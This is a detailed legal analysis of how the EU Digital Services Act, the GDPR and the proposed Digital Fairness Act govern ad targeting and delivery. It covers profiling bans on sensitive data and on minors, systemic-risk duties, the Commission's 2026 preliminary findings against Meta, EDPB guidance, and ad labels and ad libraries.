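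The Act puts a few duties directly on businesses that use platforms. Under Article 30, traders on online marketplaces are liable for the accuracy of the identity and contact details they provide. This duty applies only where customers can buy on the platform itself, so it does not cover an ad that sends them to the shop's own website. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also demand information from any business that may know about a suspected breach. Neither duty concerns who sees an ad.

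### Which duties concern the audience

The DSA imposes more duties on larger services. Most of its rules on ads apply to "online platforms", which store their users' content and spread it to the public. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt. The strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month.

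Nine provisions affect how an ad reaches its audience or what outsiders can learn about it. In the table, "online platforms" excludes small platforms that are exempt.

| Provision | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Targeting, delivery or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(1)(d): tell users the main reasons they see an ad | Online platforms | Showing any ad to any user | Both |
| Article 26(3): no ads based on profiling with special-category data | Online platforms | Showing an ad on that basis | Targeting; delivery is disputed |
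| Article 27: explain recommender systems in the terms and conditions | Online platforms | Using a recommender system | Delivery, if the rule covers ads |
| Article 28(2): no ads to minors based on profiling with their data | Online platforms | Being reasonably certain that the user is a minor | Both |
| Article 34: assess systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | Designation, then at least once a year | Both |
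| Article 35: reduce those risks | Very large platforms and search engines | Finding a systemic risk | Both |
| Article 38: offer recommendations without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Using a recommender system | Delivery, if the rule covers ads |
| Article 39: keep a public library of ads | Very large platforms and search engines | Showing ads | Both |
| Article 40: give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Very large platforms and search engines | A request that meets the Act's conditions | Both |

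Only Articles 26(3) and 28(2) ban a way of choosing an audience, the first when it uses sensitive (special-category) data and the second when the user is a minor. A job ad that reaches only adult men breaks neither ban, because sex is not special-category data. The other seven provisions require platforms to disclose information, offer a choice or manage risks. The European think tank interface observes that the DSA does not regulate online advertising extensively and concentrates on areas such as user complaints, recommender systems and risk assessments.

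### What counts as an advertisement

The profiling bans apply only to "advertisements". Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as information that is meant to promote somebody's message, whether or not the purpose is commercial, and that an online platform presents on its own interface "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The definition therefore includes paid messages from political parties, governments and charities, but leaves out a good deal of marketing.

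Suppose a gym posts a video on its Facebook page, and Facebook's software recommends it to people who seem likely to watch it. The video is not an advertisement under the DSA, because the gym has paid nothing. If the gym pays Facebook €50 to show the video to more people, it becomes an advertisement. If the gym instead pays a fitness influencer €500 to praise the gym in a post, that post is not an advertisement, because the money goes to the influencer, not the platform. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the same distinction in *The regulation of digital advertising under the DSA*, citing Duivenvoorde and Goanta (2023) in support.

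The payment rule is easy to apply because a platform always knows when somebody has paid it to promote a post. For an influencer's post, the platform often has to rely on the influencer to say that the post is commercial. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare this and to label the declared posts. Very large platforms must also include these posts in their ad libraries, but the profiling bans do not apply to the posts.

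The payment test also means the DSA can treat two uses of the same inference differently. Article 26(3) is relevant if a platform infers that a user is depressed and uses this to show them a clinic's paid ad, but not if it uses the same inference to recommend the clinic's unpaid video. The GDPR still applies to the unpaid recommendation. The distinction may become harder to justify as companies such as Meta build models that recommend both ads and unpaid content.

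The definition also leaves unclear whether it covers ads on other companies' websites, which an ad network usually places. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that ad networks are online platforms too, because they store ads for advertisers and spread them to the public. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such storage as a form of hosting in a 2010 case about Google's AdWords. However, the ad appears on a page of, for example, a news site rather than the network's own. The researchers answer that the Act's definition of an interface includes part of a website, and that viewers can click on the ad or report it to the network.

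They call this conclusion tentative, and when they wrote, the Commission had not designated any ad network as very large. If they are wrong, the DSA's profiling bans may not apply to many ads on news sites, because a site that publishes its own articles is not normally an online platform either. Data protection law would still apply to those ads.

### Do the recommender rules cover ads?

In *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?*, Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argue that Articles 27 and 38, the rules on recommender systems, apply to ads. They reason that ads are information, so a system that suggests or prioritises them fits the Act's definition of a recommender system. They conclude that a very large ad network would have to offer a version of its ad system that does not use profiling. By the same reasoning, every Facebook or TikTok user in the EU could ask for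 ads chosen without profiling.

No other rule in the DSA would give adults that choice. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban all advertising based on profiling, but the final text bans it only for minors and for special-category data.

The Act's definition of a recommender system supports the argument, since it makes no exception for information that somebody has paid to promote. Meta has also called its ad software a recommendation system. Vicinanza's *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act* discusses the ad rules as part of the Act's regulation of recommender systems.

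The Act's structure gives some reason to doubt that ad systems are a type of recommender system. Article 34 lists recommender systems and "systems for selecting and presenting advertisements" as separate factors, and Article 35 lists changes to each as separate remedies. If one included the other, the drafters would not have needed to name both. The entry on recommender systems in Article 34 weakens this argument, because it also includes "any other relevant algorithmic system", which must cover ad systems in any case, so the drafters evidently accepted some overlap.

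Article 26 supports a better objection. It already sets a stricter rule for ads, requiring a platform to explain each ad to each person who sees it instead of describing its system in general terms. Lawmakers who regulated ads in that much detail would probably have mentioned them in Article 38 if they had meant to let everyone opt out of profiling. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply, in effect, that both sets of rules apply, and nothing in the text prevents this. Their reading fits the definition best, but a platform would have a serious defence in court.

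Even if they are right, an opt-out would do little to reduce skew, because a woman who never saw a job ad doesn't know she missed it and so has no reason to change her settings.

### The duty to assess and reduce risks

Articles 34 and 35 avoid this dispute because they name ad systems explicitly. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large platform must look for systemic risks that arise from the design, operation or use of its service in the EU. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* summarises the four categories:

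- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The platform must consider how its ad systems, recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions and use of data affect each risk. It then judges how severe and how likely the harm is, considering, for example, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. The platform must keep the supporting documents, including data from tests of its algorithms.

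If the platform finds a risk, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce that risk. The article's examples include testing and adapting algorithms, adapting ad systems, and limiting or adjusting how the platform presents ads. A recital also suggests cutting off advertising revenue for particular information.

These duties apply even if no one used a forbidden criterion. The profiling bans do not help the women who missed the job ad in the earlier example, but under Article 34 a very large platform would have to consider whether its system regularly steers job ads away from women. Non-discrimination is among the rights it must protect, and the recitals list the "discriminatory presentation of advertisements" among the significant risks of online advertising. If the platform found such a pattern, it could adjust its bids, as Meta did for housing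 ads in the United States.

But the duties leave much to the platform's judgement. The Act does not define "systemic", and one skewed job ad would hardly qualify. The platform assesses the risks itself and chooses its own remedy, and it must take account of freedom of expression and its own economic capacity. It could argue that a difference between audiences reflects what people want to see. Unlike the US settlement on housing ads, Article 35 sets no numerical limit on skew.

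An independent auditor examines the platform's compliance every year, and the platform must give the auditor access to relevant data, including data on algorithms. The Commission can demand documents and explanations, and it can fine a platform whose assessment or remedies fall short. Smaller platforms have no duties under Articles 34 and 35, however skewed their ad delivery is.

### Two preliminary findings against Meta

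In 2026 the Commission used these risk duties against Meta over both its recommendations and its ads. On 10 July it issued a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook was in breach, objecting to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It had made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, 2026).

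According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess how these features affect users' physical and mental well-being and disregarded information on how much time minors spend on the apps at night. Users could easily dismiss its time-management tools, and its parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

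That last demand concerns what the ranking system is built to achieve, not whether it uses a forbidden kind of data. The equivalent for ads would be a demand to change the prediction of who will click or buy. The July announcement does not mention ads, though, and such a demand would be harder to frame because the advertiser picks the optimisation goal.

Meta spokesperson Ben Walters said the findings ignored steps the company had taken to protect teenagers, such as its Teen Accounts, according to Le360's *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive' features* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Meta also said it shared the Commission's aim of safe experiences for teenagers and would "continue to engage constructively". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis for the findings "contestable" and saw the decision as mainly strategic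 and symbolic. Article 35 leaves the choice of remedy to the platform, but the Commission named the features it wanted Meta to change. A separate investigation continues into whether the recommender systems draw minors into "rabbit holes" of content.

The second finding was about ads. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. In the Commission's view, Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe this risk was, and had failed to learn from experience even though the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports. The Commission also criticised Meta's measures against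 fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and its tools for reporting such ads.

The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, making ads easier to report, training human reviewers, detecting scams proactively and exchanging warnings with banks. None of them changes how Meta's system selects who sees an ad. Because that system favours people who are likely to respond, it may well show scams to those most likely to fall for them. The omission is understandable, since nobody should see scams at all, but the finding gives little guidance on lawful ads that reach a skewed audience.

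Meta "firmly" rejected the December finding, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. It also said it already verified advertisers and used AI to detect impersonation. The European consumer group BEUC welcomed the finding but called scam ads a systemic problem on several large platforms.

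Neither finding is final. In both cases, Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms a finding, it may issue a non-compliance decision and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion.

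## Do the bans on profiling reach what the platform's system infers?

A platform breaches Article 26(3) of the DSA if it has recorded that a user is Jewish and shows her an ad for that reason. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also applies when the platform has recorded nothing of the kind, but its prediction models have learned to treat people who read about kosher cooking differently from everyone else. The answer depends on a few words in the article and on how broadly the GDPR defines sensitive data.

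### The words of the ban

Under Article 26(3), platforms may not "present advertisements" to users "based on profiling", as the GDPR defines it, "using special categories of personal data".

The ban applies to presenting an ad, which means showing it, so it takes effect when the ad appears on the screen. A platform does not breach it merely by collecting data or training a model, although doing so may breach the GDPR. The word "present" fits delivery at least as well as targeting, since delivery consists of choosing which ad to present.

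Article 26(3) also doesn't specify who must have done the profiling. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wrote in its 2025 draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR that the ban applies whether the platform or somebody else does the profiling, in a passage quoted by Zard and colleagues. On the Board's view, if a shop works out from purchases which of its customers are probably Muslim and uploads a list of them, the platform breaches the ban by showing them the shop's ad, even if it doesn't know how the shop made the list. Unlike the rule on minors in Article 28(2), Article 26(3) has no condition about what the platform knows.

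The phrase "based on profiling" clearly covers the estimated action rate, but the Act does not specify how much the profiling must contribute. An ad may win a slot mainly because the advertiser bid high, with the estimated action rate adding little. A court could ask whether the user would have seen the ad without the sensitive data, but the Act does not require that test.

Most of the dispute is over what counts as "using special categories". Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which the EU Court of Justice set out in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), covers data "revealing" a sensitive trait. Data can reveal a belief without stating it. If a record of visits to kosher recipe pages reveals a person's religion, the record is special-category data, and a model that takes the record as input uses such data even if it never labels the person "Jewish".

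Recital 69 of the DSA supports reading the ban to cover more than explicit labels. It repeats the ban and adds "including by using profiling categories based on those special categories". The word "including" shows that lawmakers did not mean to limit the ban to the sensitive data themselves, so a platform cannot escape it by renaming a group of users. But a model can score each user without putting anyone in a category, so a platform could argue from the same sentence that lawmakers had audience segments in mind. Courts can use recitals to interpret an EU law but not to extend it.

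### Three readings

Zard and colleagues distinguish three readings of the ban. The narrow reading covers only explicit targeting by a sensitive category, as when an advertiser selects "Christian". The middle reading adds criteria that reveal such a category indirectly, such as "frequently visits a Christian church". The broad reading covers any processing of data that could reveal a sensitive trait, even unintentionally. All location data might then fall under the ban, because a record of someone's movements can show where they pray or which clinic they attend.

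The researchers favour a definition of sensitive data wide enough to include narrow location targeting, for example by neighbourhood, because it can expose a person's ethnic or religious background.

The narrow reading fits the text least well. It makes the recital's reference to derived categories almost pointless, and it would let a platform sell an audience of "frequent churchgoers" a year after withdrawing one called "Christians". That leaves the middle and broad readings, and the GDPR case law matters most in choosing between them.

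### What the Court has decided about indirect disclosure

Article 26(3) uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data, so rulings on the GDPR are directly relevant to it. Three of those rulings widened the definition.

*OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of sensitive data, because readers could work out the person's sexual orientation from it. Data counts as sensitive if it can reveal such a trait through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", a phrase Zard and colleagues quote from the judgment.

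*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose from the German competition authority's objection to Meta combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps. The Court held that when a user visits a site related to a sensitive category and Meta links the visit to the user's account, Meta processes special-category data if the information can reveal a sensitive trait. This applies even if the information is wrong or Meta was not trying to obtain it. The Court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the GDPR's prohibition covers the whole set. That last point comes close to the broad reading, since ad systems collect data in bulk.

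*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon's marketplace. The Court treated the customers' order details as health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying for someone else. It required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer.

The facts of *Schrems v Meta* were closer to ad delivery. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received ads aimed at gay people. The Austrian courts found that these ads were based on an analysis of interests, including a product that a Facebook friend had liked, and not directly on his sexual orientation. The Court held, among other things, that his public mention of his orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised ads. It did not settle whether the analysis of interests was itself a use of sensitive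 data.

The three rulings that widened the definition all concerned an identifiable item, such as a name, a visit or an order, from which a person could draw a conclusion. Ad systems combine thousands of such items into a single prediction, and no human draws a conclusion from them. Zard and colleagues asked the Board to clarify whether a correlation learned by a machine counts as "comparison or deduction".

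### The industry's case for a narrower ban

The Board received 33 responses to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations, according to the EDPB's report on the consultation. Several businesses objected to an example in which a company infers religious beliefs from visits to places of worship or purchases of certain foods, predicts people's shopping habits from those beliefs and then shows them an ad.

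DOT Europe (2025), a trade association for internet companies, took this to mean that buying kosher food is in itself an "inferred religious belief". In its view, a company uses sensitive data only if it infers something sensitive about a user or attaches a sensitive attribute to them, and then shows an ad on that basis. Otherwise the industry might be unable to use any signal from videos on sensitive subjects, even if nobody had drawn a conclusion about the viewer.

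Valiuz (2025), a French company that sells advertising for retailers, gives the example of a shopper with a loyalty card who regularly buys gluten-free food and has agreed to receive offers based on past purchases. The shop shows her an ad for a new gluten-free pasta. According to Valiuz, the shop has inferred nothing about her health. It knows only what she buys, and its purpose is to offer her a relevant product. Valiuz argues that, under a ban, she could still get ads for fizzy drinks and biscuits but not for the food she chooses to eat. It says a ban would also hurt sellers of halal, kosher or dietary products, who could no longer advertise to their own customers while general brands could.

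Valiuz and IAB Europe (2025), the online advertising industry's trade body, wanted the Board to treat data as sensitive only if there is both an intention to reveal the trait and an actual inference. The law firm Bird & Bird offers some support for a limit of this kind. It considers that a user's statement that they have visited a place associated with a religion is not generally sensitive data by itself.

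The industry can also argue from the structure of the DSA. Lawmakers considered banning all ads based on profiling and decided against it. If nearly every trace of behaviour can reveal a sensitive trait, the broad reading would impose that ban anyway. It would also make Article 28(2), which bans profiling minors with any personal data, largely redundant, because Article 26(3) would already stop nearly all profiling for ads. This is a strong reason to reject the broad reading, whatever the Court has held about the GDPR.

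The same reasoning does not justify the intent test. The Court rejected that test in the Bundeskartellamt case, and the pharmacist in *Lindenapotheke* had not inferred anything about his customers' health. Valiuz has a better argument, that the ban covers only *profiling* and a shop that sends a pasta offer to everyone who bought pasta may not be evaluating anyone. This may hold for a plain list of past buyers, but it fails once an ad system estimates how likely each person on the list is to buy, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's behaviour.

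Companies also disputed the Board's right to interpret the DSA, which the Commission and national regulators enforce. The *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2025), from a think tank funded by more than 85 member companies, raised this objection, and DOT Europe listed the paragraphs on the sensitive-data ban among those the Board should reconsider. The objection is partly right, because the Board can explain "profiling" and "special categories", which are GDPR terms, but has no special authority over "present" or "based on".

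Finally, DOT Europe relied on another sentence of recital 69, which leaves obligations under data protection law unaffected, to call for a "balanced interpretation" where the GDPR would allow the processing. That sentence preserves duties, but it does not turn a GDPR permission into an exception from the DSA. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that laws that apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR can still restrict what its general rules on lawful processing would allow.

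### The Board's final guidelines

The Board adopted the final text of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) on 17 September 2026, and in the summary it rejected DOT Europe's argument. It said the ban applies even if the platform has a legal basis for the processing and can rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data, such as explicit consent. In an earlier factsheet for the public, the EDPB (2025) said more simply that platforms should "never" show targeted ads based on this kind of data.

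The Board said less about inferences. Its 2025 draft called the scope of sensitive data "very broad" and included data that a company derives from profiling, following the Court's rulings. Its consultation report lists two changes to the advertising section, which are a paragraph on the legal basis for telling users why they see an ad and a footnote on automated decisions. Neither concerns the sensitive-data ban, which suggests that the draft's position survived, including the view that the ban applies regardless of who does the profiling. However, the Board did not present its list of changes as complete. The list does not include the industry's intent test or the researchers' request for a rule on learned signals.

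National data protection authorities will follow the guidelines when they apply the GDPR. The guidelines do not bind the Commission when it enforces the DSA against a very large platform, and the Court of Justice has final authority on how both laws are interpreted.

### A user who reads kosher recipes

Suppose a woman often visits kosher recipe pages, and a platform's tracking pixel reports the visits. The platform has no field for religion, but its model has learned from millions of users that people with a history like hers respond to certain ads. The model summarises her behaviour as a list of numbers close to theirs.

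An online grocer wants orders for its Passover range. It allows the platform to show its ad to every adult in the country and bids €5 per order. Using one woman's recipe history, the platform's model predicts a 2% chance that she will order, so showing her the ad is worth €0.10. For most users, the predicted chance is 0.1% and the value is €0.005. The best rival ad is worth €0.06, so she sees the grocer's ad and most people do not. She would not have seen it without her recipe history.

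A phone company is also advertising, at €30 per contract. The model estimates a 0.30% chance that she will sign up, which makes showing her the ad worth €0.09. Without the recipe pages, the estimate would be 0.29%, worth €0.087. She would see the phone ad either way, although the model used her recipe history.

The table shows how the ban would apply to these ads and to some variations. The last column applies the test that Valiuz and IAB Europe proposed.

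| What happens | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading | Intent and inference required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grocer selects users whom the platform has inferred to be Jewish and labelled as such | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| The grocer selects users "interested in kosher recipes" | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| The grocer selects everyone, and the model raises her score because of the recipe pages | Allowed | Disputed | Banned | Allowed |
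| The phone company selects everyone, and the recipe pages barely change her score | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| The grocer's ad appears to everyone who opens a recipe page | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is a hard case. The argument for applying a ban is that the platform used data that reveal her religion to predict her behaviour, and she saw the ad as a result. The outcome is the same as in the second row, where the grocer asked for it. The argument against is that the model predicted that she would buy groceries, not that she is Jewish, and she may be a cook who likes the food. There is also no "criterion" to examine under the middle reading.

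The Court's rulings favour a ban here. Under the Bundeskartellamt judgment, the visits can be special-category data whether or not she is Jewish and whether or not Meta or anyone else wanted to know. The estimated action rate is profiling, and the platform used the visits to calculate it. Article 26(3) does not require a person to have chosen a criterion. But a court that applies the ban to the grocer's ad will need a reason not to apply it to the phone company's, which used the same data. Asking whether the sensitive data affected who saw the ad would provide that reason and keep the middle reading from becoming the broad one.

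### Why the ban is hard to check

A regulator can check the first two rows by reading the list of options a platform offers advertisers. The third row has no such list, because Meta ranks ads using a numerical summary of each user, and the numbers do not each stand for a named trait. Information about religion may be spread over many of them, mixed with information about age, income and taste in food.

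A regulator with access to the system could train a simple classifier to guess users' religion from those numbers. Accurate guesses would show that the numbers contain this information, but not that the ranking of ads depends on it. To show that, the regulator would have to remove the information, score the same ads again and see who would have received different ones. Removing it is difficult because other signals, such as location or the days someone is offline, can also indicate religion.

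Both tests also need a sample of users whose religion the regulator knows, and data on religion is special-category data. CIPL suggested that the Board clarify whether platforms may process sensitive data solely to find bias and discrimination, on grounds of substantial public interest. Without such permission, a platform may be unable to check its own system lawfully.

Outsiders have even less information. The American audits of race relied on public voter records, but European researchers have no comparable register of religion or health. Platforms do not report the religion of an ad's audience. An auditor could build test accounts that visit kosher pages and compare their ads with those shown to other accounts, but would still not know whether the model had responded to the pages or to something else the accounts did.

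Zard and colleagues add that a model may respond to signals that nobody would recognise as sensitive, such as patterns of cursor movement that could single out elderly people or people with neurological conditions. They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that the law would treat algorithmic targeting as prohibited unless the platform can use explainable-AI tools to disclose the precise criteria its system used.

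That would solve the regulator's problem, but it might in effect ban automated delivery. Tools that explain a model's output usually give an approximation, and possibly no large ad system could meet a demand for the precise criteria. A less drastic rule would require platforms to run removal tests like those described above and give regulators the results. Article 35 of the DSA provides a basis for this, since it already lists testing algorithms as a way to reduce risks.

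The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (October 2026) concluded that the DSA had not increased transparency about how well large platforms' measures prevent harm from their ad systems. It warned that the growing use of AI could worsen the conflict between the ad market and the aims of EU law.

### LinkedIn and X

The best-known disputes under Article 26(3) have concerned what advertisers could select. In February 2024 four civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Global Witness, complained to the Commission about LinkedIn, which let advertisers target users by the groups they had joined. Membership of a group can reveal a person's politics, health or sexual orientation. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March. In June LinkedIn switched the option off for users in the EU, saying it wanted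 to prevent any misconception that advertisers could indirectly target people by sensitive traits.

The complaint relied on the middle reading, because a group is only a proxy for a trait. LinkedIn responded by changing only an advertiser option, without a ruling on whether that reading is correct. It did not announce that its own models would stop using group membership to predict who will respond to an ad, so a job ad open to everyone could still reach members of a particular group more often.

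The complaint against X in July 2025 had the same limit. Nine organisations, including AI Forensics and European Digital Rights, submitted it to the Commission and to Arcom, the French regulator responsible for the DSA. They had searched X's public ad library and found that advertisers, including well-known brands, had used keywords related to political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation to select or exclude people. The groups could document only the targeting, because the library records the advertiser's settings but not the signals X's system then used to choose among the eligible users.

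The evidence outsiders can use in a complaint comes from the advertiser's side. If platforms keep replacing advertisers' criteria with automated audiences, such complaints will become harder to bring, even if the systems use the same sensitive signals as before.

### What the bans leave out

An advertiser can avoid both profiling bans by choosing where an ad appears instead of choosing its audience. Zard and colleagues found that political advertisers can place different messages on YouTube channels for Christian, Muslim or Jewish viewers without processing any viewer's data. Generative AI makes it easy to compile long lists of suitable channels. Goga and others had earlier shown that advertisers could reach children by selecting videos clearly made for them.

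The researchers recommend widening the definition of advertising based on profiling to include any attempt to estimate a user's association with a trait, even from the content on the page. This would close the gap, but the Board could hardly do it in guidelines, because Article 26(3) uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires personal data. The wider definition would also affect advertising that few people object to, such as an ad for kosher wine in a Jewish newspaper's online edition.

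The bans may not always reach ads targeted by traits that users declare. Suppose a user lists her political party on her profile. Bird & Bird explains, in another example, that under the GDPR an environmental group might lawfully target her with her explicit consent or because she has manifestly made the information public. The DSA forbids this on either ground if the ad is based on profiling. But an advertiser could argue that matching an ad to a declared fact is not profiling, since nobody has evaluated or predicted anything. The argument could succeed if the platform showed the ad to every declared member of the party in turn. On a platform that auctions each slot, the argument probably fails and the ban applies, because the system still predicts how each member will respond.

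### Minors and "reasonable certainty"

The ban in Article 28(2) covers ad delivery much more clearly. A platform may not show a minor an ad based on profiling that uses any of the minor's personal data, sensitive or not. Choosing an ad for a 15-year-old by estimating how likely she is to click, based on the videos she has watched, is enough to breach the ban, and regulators don't have to work out what the model inferred about her. The ban applies even if the minor consents, as lawyers at Pinsent Masons pointed out when the Board published its draft.

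The ban's weakness is that it applies only when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and Article 28(3) adds that platforms need not process additional personal data to find out. The Act does not define reasonable certainty. If a user gives her age as 15, the platform clearly knows she is a minor. If she claims to be 19 but a model the platform already uses estimates a 70% chance that she is under 18, it is unclear whether the ban applies. A platform that makes no such estimate faces less legal risk.

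In the final guidelines, the Board accepted that Article 28 can justify processing personal data to learn users' ages if the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it said that platforms should avoid methods that identify users unambiguously, and that Article 28 alone does not allow them to store an estimated age permanently. CIPL had objected that a platform that cannot keep the result must check the same child repeatedly, collecting more data each time. After the consultation, the Board acknowledged that another law or legal basis may justify keeping a user's age or age range.

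The protection therefore depends on what a platform knows, but the data it uses to deliver ads may be rich enough to separate most children from adults. A model can learn that people who watch certain videos after school respond to certain toys without anyone asking how old they are. Whether this makes the platform "aware" of their age is the same problem as in the kosher recipes example, but under a different article.

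### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Both DSA bans apply only to online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would extend the bans to other businesses and replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analyses the proposal. Article 12 would prohibit traders from targeting ads based on profiling if the profiling uses special-category data or the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. Platforms that the DSA bans already cover would be exempt.

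The change would matter most outside the large platforms, for example on news sites, where it is uncertain whether the DSA bans apply. Article 12 would make that question less important, provided the businesses involved count as traders. It would presumably also cover small platforms, which the DSA exempts from its bans.

For an ad on Facebook or Instagram, the platform's own duties would stay the same, and the new obligation would fall on the advertiser. An advertiser that uploads a list of customers it believes to be ill would then breach consumer law as well as the GDPR. Article 12's effect is less clear for an advertiser that sets a goal and a budget and leaves the audience to the platform. If the system finds people with diabetes for a seller of sugar-free food, the seller benefits from profiling it did not carry out and cannot see. "Targeting" in the ordinary sense describes the seller's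 choices, and the seller made almost none. Unless lawmakers clarify this, the article will probably apply to what advertisers select and leave delivery to the DSA.

The proposal carries over the limits of the DSA's rule on minors. Traders would not have to process additional data to find out whether a consumer is a minor. According to the blog's analysis, this is one reason the prohibitions are narrower than they appear.

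The Commission also left out a broader ban, included in the preferred option of its impact assessment, on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Its absence from Article 12 matters because many vulnerabilities are not special-category data. Debt, loneliness after a divorce and a recent bereavement are not on the GDPR's list, yet an ad system can learn that people in these situations respond to offers of expensive credit. Article 13 of the proposal does protect vulnerable consumers against harmful personalised prices, if the trader knows of their vulnerability with reasonable certainty. The proposal could therefore specifically prohibit a lender from charging a vulnerable person more because of a profile, but not from using the profile to decide to show her its ad.

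The general rules on unfair practices might still cover the worst cases. The proposal would update their test of vulnerability to include a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches with an EU-wide dimension. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

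## Do ad labels and ad libraries show who chose the audience?

The DSA requires every online platform above a size threshold to label each ad with the reasons the user is seeing it. Very large platforms must also keep a public library of their ads, which the Act calls a repository. The label rule covers the platform's choices as well as the advertiser's, while the library rule mainly covers the advertiser's plan. In practice, readers usually can't tell from either who chose what.

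### Two duties with different wording

Article 26(1)(d) requires a platform to give each user "meaningful information" about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient". The information must be available in real time and directly from the ad. The wording does not distinguish between parameters set by the advertiser and those set by the platform. If an advertiser selects people aged 25 to 40 and the platform's model then picks one 30-year-old because he seems likely to buy, both choices helped determine the recipient. Recital 68 supports this reading because it asks platforms to explain the logic they used and, where they relied on profiling, the main profiling criteria. If users can change the parameters, the label must also tell them how.

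Article 39 is narrower. The library must record whether an ad "was intended to be presented specifically to one or more particular groups" and, if so, the main parameters used for that purpose, including any that excluded people. The advertiser normally has that intention, and a platform can argue that its system does not and only estimates who will respond.

The library must also contain the ad itself, the advertiser, the payer, the dates and the number of people reached. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the platform must break this number down by member state or targeted group. The article does not clearly require a breakdown by sex if the advertiser did not target by sex.

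Recital 95 goes further. Under it, entries should include "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria", particularly when ads reach minors or other vulnerable people. Article 39 sets only the minimum contents of an entry, and a regulator could use the recital to interpret "intended" broadly. That reading would fit a lookalike audience, which the platform deliberately assembles, better than a skew that emerges from thousands of separate auctions.

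### The job ad under both rules

In the earlier example, an employer made every adult in its city eligible to see a job ad, but only men saw it. The table compares what the two rules would reveal about that ad and about one the employer aimed only at men.

| Why only men saw the ad | Full label under Article 26 | Minimum library entry under Article 39 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer selected only men | Sex, age and city | Men in the city as the targeted group, and the number reached |
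| The employer selected all adults, and the platform predicted that men were likelier to apply | Age, city and the prediction that this user would apply | Adults in the city, and the number reached |
| The employer selected all adults, and women cost more to reach | Age, city and a prediction that was the same for women | Adults in the city, and the number reached |

If an employer selects all adults but the platform shows the ad only to men, the library entry is the same whether predictions or prices kept women out. It would also be the same if equal numbers of men and women had seen the ad. A man could learn from a full label that the platform expected him to apply, but not that no women saw the ad, and women, who never see the ad, get no label.

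Prices are the hardest cause of skewed delivery to disclose. Rival bids help determine who sees an ad, so they might count as a parameter, but a label telling a man that he was cheap to reach would not help him much. The skew would be visible only if the ad library showed who the ad had reached.

### What the labels leave out

The Act doesn't specify how detailed a label must be. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an ad aimed at men under 30. The platform could state exactly that, or only that the ad depends on age and gender. They think the exact version better fits the word "meaningful".

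In November 2024, one of them looked at his own ads and found that the platforms' explanations varied. Facebook attributed one ad to his language, age and location, and to his past interactions with ads about "video games, productivity and clothing", among other things. LinkedIn listed factors such as his employer's size and growth rate and his inferred seniority, without explaining how they mattered.

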